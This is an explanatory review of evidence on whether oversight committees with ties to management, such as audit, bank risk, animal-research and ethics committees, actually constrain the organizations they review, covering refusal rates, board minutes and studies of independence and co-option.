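# Do oversight committees staffed from within constrain organizations? Evidence from audit, bank risk, hospital ethics and technology committees

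## What a self-staffed oversight committee is

A self-staffed oversight committee reviews an organization's risky decisions, but some or all of its members have ties to the managers who make those decisions. These members may work for the managers, be appointed or paid by them, or know them socially. Listed companies have such committees for their accounts, banks for their financial risks, hospitals for disputes over treatment, universities for experiments on people and animals, and technology companies for the ethics of their products. The law requires only some organizations to have one. The committees' powers range from giving an opinion to forbidding a project.

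### How a decision passes through a committee

Suppose a surgeon at an American university wants to try a new heart valve in forty pigs. The eCFR's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)*, in the US government's online code of regulations, requires a proposal that gives the species and rough number of animals, explains why the work needs animals, and describes the operation, the pain relief and any method of killing. Because the surgery may cause more than slight pain, the surgeon must also describe in writing the search for alternatives. Staff in the university's research office check the papers and assemble the file.

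Each committee member then gets a list of the pending proposals and can refer any of them to the full committee. If nobody refers a proposal, the chair picks a qualified member to review it. That reviewer can approve the study, require changes or refer it to the full committee, but cannot reject it alone. At a full meeting, approval requires a majority of the quorum present. A member with a stake in the study may answer questions about it but may not vote. If the committee withholds approval, it must give its reasons in writing and let the surgeon respond, and it may then reconsider.

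Finally, the university's officials can reject a study that the committee has approved, but they cannot allow one to go ahead without its approval.

Similar steps can end differently at a company with an ethics council. A product manager proposes a launch, staff summarize the risks, and the council meets and objects. The chief executive reads the objection and launches the product anyway. The council has only advisory power, so management may proceed against its view, which would not be allowed if the council had binding power, as the university's committee does.

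Whether the committee's decisions are binding is only one feature of the arrangements in these two stories. Another is who chose the members, and a third is who decided what went into the file, which was often the person who wanted the project approved. The staff who prepared the file also have a reporting line, meaning a person or body they answer to and who can reward or dismiss them. They may report to the committee, to the executive whose plan is under review, or to both. Large American banks use both. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023) requires the chief risk officer, the executive who measures and reports on the bank's risks, to report directly to the risk committee and to the chief executive.

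A proposal also has to reach the committee. A committee's remit is the set of decisions that it may or must review, and some decisions fall outside it. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), which sets out the federal rules for research on people, exempts many surveys and classroom studies from committee review. When the committee does review a study, it should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the results, such as effects on public policy. A committee could therefore follow every rule and never discuss the consequence that most worries an outsider.

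Finally, committees differ in what happens to managers who ignore them. If the university's committee suspends the pig study because the surgeon departed from the approved plan, the university must report the suspension, with a full explanation, to the federal inspectors of animal research and to any federal agency funding the study. A company's council usually has no inspector to back its decisions.

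### Overlap between committee and management

Overlap means any tie between a committee and the management whose decisions it reviews. It takes five forms, and one member can have several at once.

The clearest case of self-staffing is an executive who sits on the committee. The bank rule bars current officers and anyone who was an officer in the previous three years from chairing the risk committee, but not from its other seats. A chief executive who is also a director can therefore be an ordinary member.

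Employees below the executive level staff many other committees. NIH (2025), the US government's medical research agency, advises that the chairs of its own animal committees be permanent members of its scientific staff. These chairs therefore judge experiments by colleagues, some of whom may later be in a position to judge their work.

In a third form of overlap, the head of the organization picks the members. The animal research rule requires the chief executive of the research facility to appoint the whole committee, including the one member who must have no other connection with the facility. At the University of Illinois, the chancellor appoints the *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee*, whose roster lists 21 people and marks two as non-affiliated. Another university's handbook page, *IRB Composition*, gives the choice of members to the provost, who must first consult the faculty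 senate's executive council.

A committee member who doesn't work for the organization can still have a financial tie to it. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, paid each member of its outside ethics board $5,000 a year, another $5,000 for every meeting attended, and travel costs, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), a survey of the ways a company could set up such a board. That is hardly enough to live on. But members of the Oversight Board that reviews content decisions at Meta, the owner of Facebook, reportedly earn six figures for part-time work, from a trust that Meta funds.

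The last form is a social tie. A director may have roomed with the chief executive at university, or may serve with him on a museum's board. Payrolls and letters of appointment do not record such ties, so this form is the hardest of the five to regulate or measure.

Regulators deal with overlap mainly by requiring formal independence. A member is formally independent if they pass a legal test, usually that they have no job with the organization and take no large payment from it. Under the New York Stock Exchange's rules (NYSE, 2026), a director is not independent if they have worked for the company in the past three years, or have received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period. Fees for serving as a director do not count toward the limit. Owning a large block of the company's stock does not by itself disqualify a director, because the exchange is concerned with independence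 from management. The board must also find that the director, who is one of its own members, has no "material relationship" with the company.

Formal independence thus does not rule out all overlap. A director can pass the test and still be an old friend of the chief executive, or have joined the board on his recommendation. Researchers use co-option, the share of directors who joined after the current chief executive took office, to measure some of the overlap that the test misses.

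### Five kinds of committee

An audit committee oversees a company's financial reporting. Under the eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, it hires, pays and supervises the outside accounting firm that checks the books, and resolves disagreements between that firm and management. It can also hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must provide the money the committee decides it needs. American stock exchanges may not list a company that breaks these standards unless it belongs to an exempt class. According to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, the standards apply to the whole board if a company has no separate committee, though the New York exchange requires a committee of at least three. All committee members are directors, and they may not take any consulting or advisory fee from the company. For up to a year after a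 company goes public, a minority of its committee may fall short of the independence test.

A bank's risk committee approves the bank's risk management policies and oversees how they work in practice. It does not decide on individual loans or trades. Its members are directors, at least one of whom must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm, and it meets at least quarterly. American law requires a risk committee at bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with $50 billion or more in assets, a threshold that still appeared in the eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards (Regulation YY)* in July 2026. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) has matching provisions for those above $100 billion.

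Hospital ethics committees consider disputed cases, such as whether to continue life support when a family and the doctors disagree. Many also write hospital policy and train staff. Doctors, nurses, social workers, chaplains and hospital lawyers usually fill most of the seats, often with one or two members from the local community. Most American states do not legally require hospitals to have such a committee, though a few, including Maryland, do. Accreditors expect hospitals to have some way of handling ethical disputes.

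Research review committees decide whether an experiment may go ahead. In the United States, a committee that reviews research on people is called an institutional review board. It must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The remaining seats commonly go to the institution's own researchers and staff. The law requires review for a great deal of research. Fifteen other agencies joined the health department in a common set of regulations in 1991, according to a proposal by AmeriCorps (2022), the federal volunteering agency, to adopt the same rules. The eCFR's *Review by institution* makes a board's refusal final within the institution for research under the Food and Drug Administration's separate rules, and the rule for animal research is similar.

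A corporate ethics council reviews products, research or policies for harm to the public. Companies set these councils up by choice, and their membership and powers vary widely. Some consist of employees, such as Microsoft's Aether committee, which advises the company's leaders on artificial intelligence and had 20 members in the survey by Schuett and colleagues. Others include academics and campaigners from outside. In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only council in the survey that could make binding decisions, and these were about what stays up on Facebook and Instagram. AI developers have also formed safety committees with the narrower task of judging whether a new model is safe enough to release.

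### What counts as constraint

A committee constrains an organization when its existence causes managers to drop a decision, delay it, alter it or never propose it. In the pig study, the committee might refuse the proposal, hold it for two months while a veterinarian reviews the anaesthesia, or approve it with twenty-four pigs instead of forty and stronger pain relief afterwards. Or the surgeon, anticipating the committee's response, might test the valve on a mechanical pump instead of writing a proposal.

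Alteration is an ordinary outcome under the research rules, which let committees approve a study, "require modifications" to it, or refuse it. Low-risk studies on people can go through an expedited procedure, in which the chair or an experienced member may approve the study or require changes, but only a full meeting can turn it down. Deterrence is harder to see because an abandoned idea leaves no record. This is one reason a count of refusals is a poor measure of what a committee does.

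Under this definition, a committee constrains an organization only if it changes what the organization decides or when. If the surgeon had already decided on twenty-four pigs to save money, the committee that asked for twenty-four changed nothing. A long and searching meeting is not a constraint either if the organization would have made the same decision on the same day without the committee. Such a meeting may have other uses, such as reassuring the public or recording who knew what.

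### Two expectations about insiders

On one view, insiders approve what their superiors want, even when they are neither dishonest nor timid. A chief executive who picks the members will tend to pick people who think as he does, and an employee who has spent a decade at a company may have come to share its idea of an acceptable risk. Members who disagree have good reason to keep quiet if they expect to lose the argument and be punished for starting it. Schuett and colleagues note that members of an internal ethics board have less protection from reprisals when they argue for unwelcome measures, and that senior management can disband the board when it likes.

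The other view is that insiders have advantages outsiders lack. An outside committee that meets four times a year knows little beyond what is in the file. An employee hears about a project early, knows which test the team skipped and whom to ask about it, and can suggest a change informally before anyone's reputation depends on the plan. Managers may also talk more freely to a colleague than to an outside critic, and take the colleague's objection more seriously because it comes from someone who understands the work. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that internal boards get information more easily and better understand the organization's norms and culture, while an external board may take longer to learn either.

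Both views predict that the committee will refuse few proposals, either because members give way or because they resolve the difficulties before the vote. The views differ on how much proposals change beforehand. If insiders merely approve, proposals should change little, but if insiders use what they know, they should obtain larger changes than outsiders could.

The two views also need not conflict for every kind of overlap between a committee and the organization it oversees. A member who works for the organization knows it but also has a reason to keep quiet. A friend the chief executive picks from outside may be loyal without knowing the organization, and a tenured scientist on a university's animal committee may know the university and have little to fear from speaking up.

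## What a low rate of refusals can and cannot show

Boards of directors rarely refuse proposals. In South Korea's largest business groups, boards passed 99.54% of the items before them exactly as managers had proposed, according to the competition regulator's latest figures (김, 2026, *총수일가 미등기임원 재직 상장사 30% 돌파…이사회 안건 99.54% 원안 가결*). Korean newspapers call such boards rubber stamps. A committee's refusal rate, the share of submitted proposals it turns down, can be near zero because management is in control, but also because managers fear the committee and bring it few proposals that it might refuse.

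### The arithmetic of refusals

For a committee to refuse a flawed proposal, a manager has to submit it, the committee has to notice the flaw, and the committee has to act on what it noticed. The refusal rate is therefore

r = b × d × a

where b is the share of submitted proposals that have a serious flaw, d is the chance that the committee detects a flaw, and a is the chance that it refuses the proposal once it has detected one.

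Suppose managers send 1,000 proposals to a committee they fear, and only 20 are flawed. The committee detects 90% of the flaws and acts on 90% of those, so it refuses about 16 proposals and lets about 4 flawed ones through. At another company, managers send 1,000 proposals to a committee they control, and 160 are flawed. This committee detects half of the flaws but acts on only a fifth of those, so it also refuses 16 proposals but lets 144 flawed ones through.

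Nobody could distinguish the two committees by their refusals alone. Both have a refusal rate of 1.6%, but about 0.4% of all proposals go through flawed under the feared committee, compared with 14.4% under the captive one.

The formula leaves out sound proposals that a committee refuses by mistake. If the feared committee wrongly refused 1% of its 980 sound proposals, its refusals would rise from 16 to about 26, and more than a third of those would be mistakes. A high refusal rate can therefore come from poor judgement or from vigilance.

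Comparing boards that have different amounts of overlap with management helps a little. In the Korean regulator's 2024 figures, boards passed every item as proposed at companies where the controlling family held 30% or more of the seats, and 99.3% of items where it held less than 10%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *163 Companies with Unregistered Executives Who Do Not Take Responsibility*. The pattern appeared again in December 2026, when pass rates were also higher on boards with fewer outside directors, according to 이데일리's *총수일가 비중 높을수록 ‘거수기 이사회’…17개사 안건 100% 가결* (2026). We would expect this if directors on family-dominated boards were less willing to act. But the gap in 2024 was only seven items in a thousand, and family-dominated companies may differ from the rest in size, business and what they send to the board.

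### Proposals that managers never submit

The value of b in the formula depends on d and a, so it is not a fixed property of the organization. The dependence comes from the anticipation effect: managers choose what to submit, and they may withhold or improve a proposal because they expect a refusal.

Let p stand for d × a, the chance that the committee refuses a flawed proposal. Suppose that 20% of proposals are flawed when managers expect no refusals, and that this share falls linearly to zero as p rises to 100%. The refusal rate is then 0.2 × (1 − p) × p. If p is 10%, the committee refuses 1.8% of all proposals, and another 16.2% are flawed but go through. If p is 90%, it again refuses 1.8%, but only 0.2% are flawed and go through. The refusal rate peaks at 5%, when p is 50%. A weak committee that steadily gained power would refuse more proposals at first and fewer later. The linear decline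 is only an assumption, but refusals will be rare at both extremes as long as near-certain refusal deters nearly all flawed proposals.

The clearest evidence that managers anticipate refusals comes from votes by shareholders, not committees. Until 2024, a company listed in London needed its shareholders' approval to buy a business more than 25% of its own size on any of several measures, such as assets or profits. Becht, Polo and Rossi (2016), in *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?*, studied 1,264 acquisitions announced between 1992 and 2010, of which 383 needed a vote. Shareholders approved every deal that reached a vote. Becht and colleagues point out that shareholders could have been passive and willing to approve anything, or managers could have proposed only deals they knew would pass.

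The stock market's reaction supports the second reading. Shareholders gained $13.6 billion in total when their companies announced deals that needed a vote, and lost $3 billion on the smaller deals that needed none. Large and small deals differ in other ways, but deals just above the 25% line, which needed a vote, still did about 3 percentage points better than deals just below it. The number of deals did not drop at the line, which suggests that managers did not abandon acquisitions to escape the vote. Instead, they seem to have paid less. Of 20 deals that needed a vote and fell through, 14 went to a rival bidder who faced no such vote.

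In one well-known case, a company failed to anticipate its shareholders' opposition. In 2010 the insurer Prudential announced that it would buy the Asian life insurance business of its American competitor AIG. Prudential's shares fell 22% relative to the market in two days, an influential firm that advises shareholders on votes recommended against the deal, and a hedge fund objected in public. Prudential cut its offer, AIG rejected the lower price, and the purchase collapsed, so the shareholders had stopped it without voting it down.

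Shareholders risk their own money, though, and managers cannot dismiss them. A committee of the chief executive's subordinates will have the same effect only if managers believe it would refuse. An outside director told The Asia Business Daily, for its *Survey of Board Agendas at 100 Listed Affiliates of Top Conglomerates*, that Korean companies often avoid submitting items likely to fail. But given the newspaper's count, fear of outside directors is unlikely to explain most of the missing refusals. Of 2,929 items, 15 drew an opposing or withheld vote. Seven of those passed, and in most of the eight that failed or were postponed, the company's executives or controlling shareholder had already agreed with the objectors.

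Outside directors may have had more success earlier. *Board Diversity and Director Dissent in Corporate Boards* (Kim and Oh, 2017) covers 43,622 proposals at the largest listed Korean companies from 2001 to 2014. Boards rejected, deferred or modified about 1% of them, but when at least one outside director dissented, only 27% passed unchanged. But companies do not have to disclose how their executives voted, and Kim and Oh assumed that executives always voted in favour. If executives often joined the dissenters, as in the newspaper's survey, the outside directors had less power than the 27% figure suggests.

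### What the minutes of Israeli boards contain

Minutes reveal more than votes, but companies normally keep them secret. For *What do boards really do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) obtained the minutes of eleven of the 34 Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake, a group that included ports, arms makers and utilities. The state owned nine of the eleven outright and about half of each of the other two. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 board committee meetings, over one year at each company between 2007 and 2009. They were close to transcripts, and far more detailed than the minutes American boards keep, as Schwartz-Ziv (2014) explains in *Gender and Board Activeness*.

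Schwartz-Ziv read all 4,758 pages and classified 2,459 items by hand. Of these, 1,422 ended in a decision and the rest were updates. For each decision, she noted whether the outcome matched the chief executive's proposal fully, partly or not at all. For every item, she also noted whether the directors asked for more information and whether they took an initiative, such as revising the details of a lease or writing a new policy.

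The directors voted against the chief executive's proposal in 0.9% of decisions and accepted only part of it in another 1.5%, according to the longer working paper, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's *What do Boards Really Do?* (2011). Together that is about one decision in forty. The rate ranged from zero at some companies to 7.9% at another. (In the working paper's abstract the authors put disagreement with the chief executive at 3.3%, which is in fact the share of votes that were not unanimous. The published abstract has 2.5%.)

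The same directors intervened much more often in ways that stopped short of refusal. At the average company, they asked for further information on 8% of items and took an initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's proposal.

Some of this activity did not constrain management. For example, the authors counted it as a minor initiative when a board asked the chief executive to write to a regulator. But some of the questions did delay decisions. At two large companies, the chief executive asked the board to approve a costly early retirement plan. One board heard a single total for the cost and approved the plan almost at once. The other received detailed costs but also asked which employees would qualify and which jobs the company would fill again, and it approved the plan only at the next meeting, after it had the answers.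 Because both boards approved, a count of refusals would not show this difference.

The minutes also record two budget disputes which show that a board can notice a flaw without acting on it. In both, the board thought the chief executive's proposed budget was much too large. One board demanded a new budget with deep cuts. The other approved the budget unchanged after its chief executive replied that interfering with it came close to a vote of no confidence in him. In the terms of the formula, both boards detected the problem and differed only in a.

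Other important choices never came to a vote. When one company lost a major strategic partner, its chief executive picked the replacement himself and told the board afterwards. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. Even when directors did decide, they had only one option 99% of the time.

Directors were more assertive in committees than in full board meetings. The estimated odds of a vote at least partly against the chief executive were about four times as high in a committee, and the odds of a request for more information were about three and a half times as high. These estimates adjust for how many directors attended and some of their characteristics. Part of the gap may come from the subject matter, since committees spent more of their time on topics such as audits and contracts, where directors asked the most questions. Even so, a researcher who counted only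 full-board votes would have missed much of what the directors did.

Meetings with a larger share of outside directors were less likely to question or oppose the chief executive. However, the authors classed civil servants as insiders along with the company's own employees. A civil servant on such a board has ties to the owner but may have none to management. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether employees can restrain their own superiors.

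State-controlled companies may not be typical. Government ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting and whose reappointment did not depend on results. The chief executive attended nearly every meeting but could not sit on the board. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach argue that the findings still apply to other companies, because the boards resembled those of listed companies in size and experience, the law required the companies to operate on business principles, and American directors have described similar habits in interviews. They also expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. Kim and Oh are more doubtful, because shareholders had no vote on who joined the Israeli boards.

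The low refusal rate is not limited to state-owned companies, since Kim and Oh found an even lower one at private Korean companies. The ministers' role also makes the Israeli result more striking, because these directors did not owe their seats to the chief executive and still almost never voted against him. Eleven companies are a weaker basis for generalizing about how often directors asked questions or took the initiative, especially since requests for information ranged from 1% of items at one company to 21% at another. The minutes also leave out anything directors and executives settled before a meeting.

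Minutes from 29 Indian banks suggest that directors may also rarely reject proposals because they don't examine most of them closely. *Board Conduct in Banks*, by Agarwal, Kamath and colleagues, found only five recorded dissents. The average board meeting had 50 items on its agenda, compared with 8.5 in the Israeli study. The boards discussed only a fifth of the items at length, even though the study counted any request for more information or change to a proposal as lengthy discussion. Many items were routine compliance matters that may not have needed longer discussion. But a board that covers 50 items in one meeting is likely to miss flaws, even if its members are willing to object.

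### Other kinds of evidence

Researchers who cannot read minutes often compare results instead, asking whether companies with a certain kind of committee suffer less fraud or smaller losses. But the companies may have differed before they had the committee, which is called a selection effect. A cautious company may set up a strong committee because it is cautious, and would have avoided the losses anyway. A company may also set one up just after a scandal, which makes committees look harmful. Schwartz-Ziv gives an example from research on women directors. If companies with more women on their boards earn higher profits, the women may have improved the companies, or already thriving companies may have found it easier to appoint them.

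In American takeovers, managers can create a selection effect by avoiding shareholder votes. The New York Stock Exchange requires a vote when a company issues a large block of new shares, but not for an acquisition alone. When the food company Kraft bid for Cadbury in 2010, Kraft's largest shareholder, Warren Buffett, objected to the price. Kraft then changed how it would pay so that it no longer needed a vote. If other managers do the same with unpopular deals, the deals that reach a vote will be better than average even if voting improves nothing. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing directors who vote on the same proposal, as Jiang, Wan and Zhao did in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, using published votes in China.

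Outcomes are also hard to measure. Recorded fraud includes only what somebody discovered, so a committee that starts looking harder may appear to increase fraud. Four of the eleven Israeli companies replaced their chief executive or were doing so during the year studied. In at least two of those cases the board had forced him out, but the departure looked voluntary to the public, so a researcher relying on press releases would have missed the board's role.

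A natural experiment uses an outside change, such as a new law, to separate a committee's effect from a selection effect. The British takeover study relied on the 25% rule then in force, which decided which deals needed a vote and left managers little room to choose. The study found no sign of deals bunched just below the line, which would have suggested that managers were shrinking them to avoid a vote. But such a study provides its strongest evidence for cases near the line, and weaker evidence about a takeover that would double the company's size. New laws also often change several things at once, so a researcher may learn that a reform worked without learning which part of it did.

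A randomized trial removes selection effects because chance decides who gets the oversight. Becht and colleagues note that regulators have no practical reason to assign approval requirements at random, and trials of whole committees are also hard to arrange. Smaller interventions are easier to test, and researchers have run trials of ethics consultation in hospitals. But even a well-run trial can miss the anticipation effect. If doctors learn from the consultations what an ethicist will object to, they may treat every patient differently, including those in the comparison group. The trial would then underestimate the effect of the consultations.

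Interviews can uncover proposals that managers withdrew or never wrote down, which is one reason researchers have interviewed the chairs of bank risk committees. But the answers depend on what members remember and are willing to disclose. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach warn that directors may exaggerate their own contribution. A chair who says that managers improved a plan because they feared the committee may be right, but the managers may have had other reasons the chair never heard about.

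Case histories offer the most detail, especially when an official inquiry has published emails and minutes. They can establish whether a particular committee knew of a danger, and whether it raised an objection that executives overrode. However, inquiries tend to follow disasters, so they leave out committees that quietly succeeded. If investigators found that the chief executive had picked the risk committee at eight of ten collapsed banks, this would not link the practice to collapse if chief executives had also picked the committee at eight in ten of the banks that survived.

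## Who chooses the members: audit committees and the chief executive

Researchers can study who sits on a committee, and who chose them, more easily for audit committees than for most others. Thousands of companies have an audit committee and publish its members' names and business ties, and some of the errors it should have caught later become public.

The audit committee settles disputes between a company's managers and its outside auditor, such as whether to count a large sale in December's profit when the customer can still return the goods. It also reviews the company's internal controls, the routines that catch errors and theft, such as a second signature on large payments. Klein (1998), in *Economic Determinants of Audit Committee Composition and Activity*, described this continuing review of financial data and controls as the committee's primary function. The law firm Wachtell Lipton,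 in its *Audit Committee Guide* (2026), adds that the committee reviews the performance of the internal auditors and the company's compliance with the law.

If the committee sides with the auditor against executives who want to report a higher profit, the company reports the lower figure and outsiders never learn of the disagreement. Researchers therefore look for signs that a committee has failed, the most serious of which is a charge of fraud. Another is a restatement, in which a company corrects published earnings that it admits were wrong. Some researchers also look at going-concern warnings, in which an auditor expresses serious doubt that a company can survive the coming year. A committee that gives in to management may leave the auditor without support for such a warning.

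Many studies instead measure earnings management, the use of accounting discretion to raise or lower reported profit, generally within the rules. Suppose a company reports a profit of $100 million but took in only $70 million in cash. The $30 million gap consists of accruals, which are income and costs recorded in a different period from the related cash. If a statistical model predicts accruals of $20 million for such a company, researchers attribute the other $10 million to management's discretion. A company with an unusual business can look manipulative on this measure. Kim and Klein (2017), in *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes*, call the measure difficult and imprecise.

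### From insiders to full formal independence

American regulators recommended putting outsiders on audit committees long before they required it. In 1940, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, advised companies to form audit committees of directors who were not company officers. In 1974 it began requiring companies to disclose whether they had a committee and who sat on it. In 1978 the New York Stock Exchange required companies to have a committee made up solely of directors independent of management, but it let each board decide who was independent. NASDAQ, a rival exchange, required only an independent majority when it introduced its own rule in 1989.

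Boards used this freedom. Klein cites a study of 100 companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange between 1980 and 1987, in which more than a quarter had committees with a majority of affiliated directors. Affiliated directors are not current employees but have other ties to the company, such as a former job there, a family relationship with the chief executive or a contract to supply legal advice.

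Some committees also did very little. Klein describes another study, by Menon and Williams, of 200 NASDAQ companies in 1986 and 1987, before the exchange required audit committees. Of these companies, 156 had formed one, but 57 of the committees met once or not at all during the year. A national commission on fraudulent reporting found in 1987 that 69% of the companies in the SEC's recent fraud cases had an audit committee. The figure lacks a comparison with honest companies, but it shows that having a committee did not always prevent fraud.

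The modern rules began with a speech in September 1998 by Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, about the poor quality of companies' financial reports. Levitt announced a panel to recommend changes, and in December 1999 the SEC approved new rules for both exchanges. An audit committee now needed at least three members, all independent. The rules excluded close relatives of executives and barred former employees for three years, as the New York exchange still does. Kim and Klein point out that neither the panel nor the SEC explained why the minimum was three.

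Companies had eighteen months to comply, and a board could keep one member who failed the test if it judged that exceptional circumstances required it. About 2% of the companies that Kim and Klein checked, including Apple and Costco, used this exception, citing the member's experience and expertise.

In July 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, Congress made the independence requirement federal law through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Until then, an exchange's main sanction for breaking the rule was to remove a company's shares from trading, which could take years. Under the new law, a company also risked action by the SEC and lawsuits from shareholders. Companies had until 2004 to comply in full, so evidence on American audit committees with insiders comes mostly from before then.

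### When insiders could still sit

In the best-known early study, Beasley (1996) compared 75 companies that the SEC had accused of fraud between 1980 and 1991 with 75 matched companies that it had not accused. Klein reports that the two groups were about equally likely to have an audit committee, and *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2003) reports that the committees' composition did not differ either. However, Beasley found less fraud at companies with more independent boards. With so few companies, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of audit committees.

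Carcello and Neal instead studied auditors' going-concern warnings, an outcome closer to what a committee does. They reported in 2000 that, among companies in financial trouble, auditors were less likely to issue a warning when affiliated directors held more of the committee's seats. Executives of a failing company have a strong reason to talk the auditor out of a warning, and the committee can support either side. The result is therefore some evidence that affiliated members make it easier for management to press the auditor.

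Klein's work shows how hard it is to interpret such comparisons. She first asked which companies had less independent committees. She treated a chief executive as more influential if he had been on the board longer, if he sat on the nominating committee, which proposes new directors, or if the company had no such committee. Boards with more influential chief executives were more likely to put insiders and people with business ties to the company on the audit committee, and those committees met less often. But committees also varied with a company's need for monitoring and its risk of being sued, so the chief executive's preferences were not the whole explanation.

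In a later study from 2002, Klein found less earnings management at companies where independent directors held a larger share of the committee's seats. This could be a selection effect, since a dominant chief executive could fill the committee with colleagues and also manipulate the accounts, even if committees had no effect. Klein found no advantage for fully independent committees over the rest, although the exchanges had just begun to require full independence.

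By the time Agrawal and Chadha collected their data, insiders had become rare. They paired each of 159 companies that restated their earnings in 2000 or 2001 with a company of similar size in the same industry that had not. They left out technical corrections, such as those that follow a change in accounting rules. Investors took the remaining restatements seriously enough that the companies' shares fell 5.6% relative to the market over the three days around the announcement.

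On average, about 94% of committee members were independent, both at companies that restated and at those that did not. But 33% of the companies that did not restate had at least one independent committee member with a background in accounting or corporate finance, compared with 15% of those that did. Agrawal and Chadha's estimate implies that if only one of two otherwise similar companies had such an expert, and one of the two restated, the chance that it was the company with the expert was about 28%. It would be 50% if expertise made no difference.

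Almost everyone in this study was independent, including the experts, so it had little chance of detecting what independence does and doesn't prove that only expertise matters. In the earlier formula, expertise should mainly raise d (detection), and independence should mainly raise a (action). Agrawal and Chadha note that audit committees typically met only two or three times a year, which gave outsiders without accounting knowledge little opportunity to find irregularities in a large company. Careful companies may also be more likely to appoint experts, so the result on expertise could partly be a selection effect.

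In one comparison, Agrawal and Chadha found that the chief financial officer sat on the audit committee at about 10% of the companies that did not restate and only 2% of those that did. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for independent experts and other features of the board. It is a weak hint that an executive can bring the committee useful information, which is the main argument for keeping insiders.

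### What the 1999 rule changed

In a later study, Klein and Kim treated the 1999 rule as a natural experiment. Just before Levitt's speech, 41% of their 1,122 companies had a committee of three or more independent directors, and the rest would have to change. If executives at those companies had been keeping committees weak to protect themselves, the rule would benefit shareholders, and share prices should have risen as it came closer. If the companies had instead chosen the committees that suited them best, their shares should have done no better than those of other companies, and perhaps worse.

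Kim and Klein picked eight dates, from Levitt's speech to the SEC's approval, and compared share returns around each date with the returns expected from movements in the wider market. The eight differences in their table average about 0.05% (the paper's text gives 0.48%), too small to distinguish from zero. Companies that had to change did no better than those that already complied, even if they had recently restated their earnings. Shares of companies with only two independent directors on the whole board did somewhat worse, perhaps because these companies had to find and pay at least one more.

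Share prices reflect only what investors expected, so Kim and Klein also looked at later accounts. They followed 920 companies, 536 of which had to change their committees, and compared the year before the speech with the year after the deadline. They subtracted the change at the companies that already complied from the change at the others. This difference-in-differences method removes effects common to both groups, such as a general increase in restatements. They found no significant difference between the two groups' changes in restatements, fraud or earnings management.

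The estimate is imprecise because few companies restate in any given year. The published margin of error for the rule's effect runs from a cut of nearly two-thirds in the odds of a restatement to an increase of about two-fifths. Also, by 2002 only 67% of the companies had the required committee of at least three members, all independent, though some of the others fell short only because the researchers' database defined independence more strictly than the exchanges did. Kim and Klein doubt that weak enforcement explains the result, because the shares of non-complying companies did not gain either when Congress was about to write the requirement into law.

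The rule also made a smaller change than its wording suggests. In 1998 the average committee was already 81% independent, so many companies had to replace only one or two members. We cannot infer from that change what would happen if a company replaced a committee full of executives. In Klein's 2002 study, which fits this reading, the share of independent members mattered but complete independence brought no further benefit.

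This is one reason a natural experiment can produce different results from a cross-sectional study, which compares different companies over the same period. The cross-sectional study may include committees with many insiders, whereas the natural experiment covers only the changes that the law forced. Another reason is the selection effect, because a rule can make a company copy a well-run company's committee but not its honest executives or competent accounts department.

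Pooling the studies makes the correlation more precise but doesn't remove this problem. *Board Independence and Corporate Misconduct* (Neville, Byron and colleagues, 2019) combined 135 studies from more than 20 countries and found that companies with more independent boards generally had less misconduct, including accounting fraud, regulatory breaches and price-fixing. According to White's *Study*, the announcement by Lehigh University, where two of the researchers work, the studies covered nearly 80,000 companies, and independence on the audit committee had the strongest correlation of the forms compared. Companies with independent audit committees had less misconduct even in highly corrupt countries, where independence on the whole board seemed to help less.

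The pooled result makes it unlikely that the link between committee independence and good conduct is a chance finding from a few samples. But the evidence for requiring every member to be independent is much weaker than the evidence that independent committees and honest accounts tend to go together.

### Independent directors who owe their seats to the chief executive

The 1999 rule may also have achieved little because it regulated members' ties to the company but not how they were chosen. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) proposed that a director who joins under the current chief executive is likely to feel some loyalty to him, whether or not the director is legally independent. To test this, they introduced a measure called co-option, the share of a board's directors who joined during the current chief executive's tenure.

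A board with two executives and eight formally independent directors is 80% independent by the usual measure. But if five of those eight joined under the current chief executive, only three independent directors were there before him. Coles and colleagues call the share of such directors on the board non-co-opted independence, which here is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. Co-option is at least 50%, since it counts the five newcomers and any executive who joined the board under the same chief executive.

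If the chief executive now leaves and an outsider takes over, all eight independent directors immediately become non-co-opted, though they are the same people. The new chief executive has to wait for vacancies or enlarge the board to bring in his own directors, so co-option tends to rise with a chief executive's tenure. To check that they were not simply measuring the effect of long tenure, Coles and colleagues repeated their tests using only the part of co-option that tenure could not predict, and the results were similar.

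The data cover companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, from 1996 to 2010. On the average board, 69% of directors were independent by the usual measure, but 47% of all directors had been appointed under the current chief executive. Only about a third were both independent and appointed before that chief executive took office.

Boards with a larger share of co-opted directors were less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor results. About 2.5% of chief executives left before the age of 60 each year, which the researchers used as a rough sign of dismissal. Such departures are normally more likely after poor share returns. When co-option was 32 percentage points (one standard deviation) above average, this link was almost two-thirds weaker, and on a fully co-opted board it nearly disappeared.

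The same increase in co-option was associated with about 7% more pay for the chief executive, or some $345,000 a year, but pay was not tied more closely to results. It was also associated with 3% more spending on buildings and equipment, though this result disappeared when Coles and colleagues compared companies within an industry instead of following each company over time. The usual measure of independence explained little about dismissals or pay. They found much the same pattern when they counted only the co-opted directors who were formally independent.

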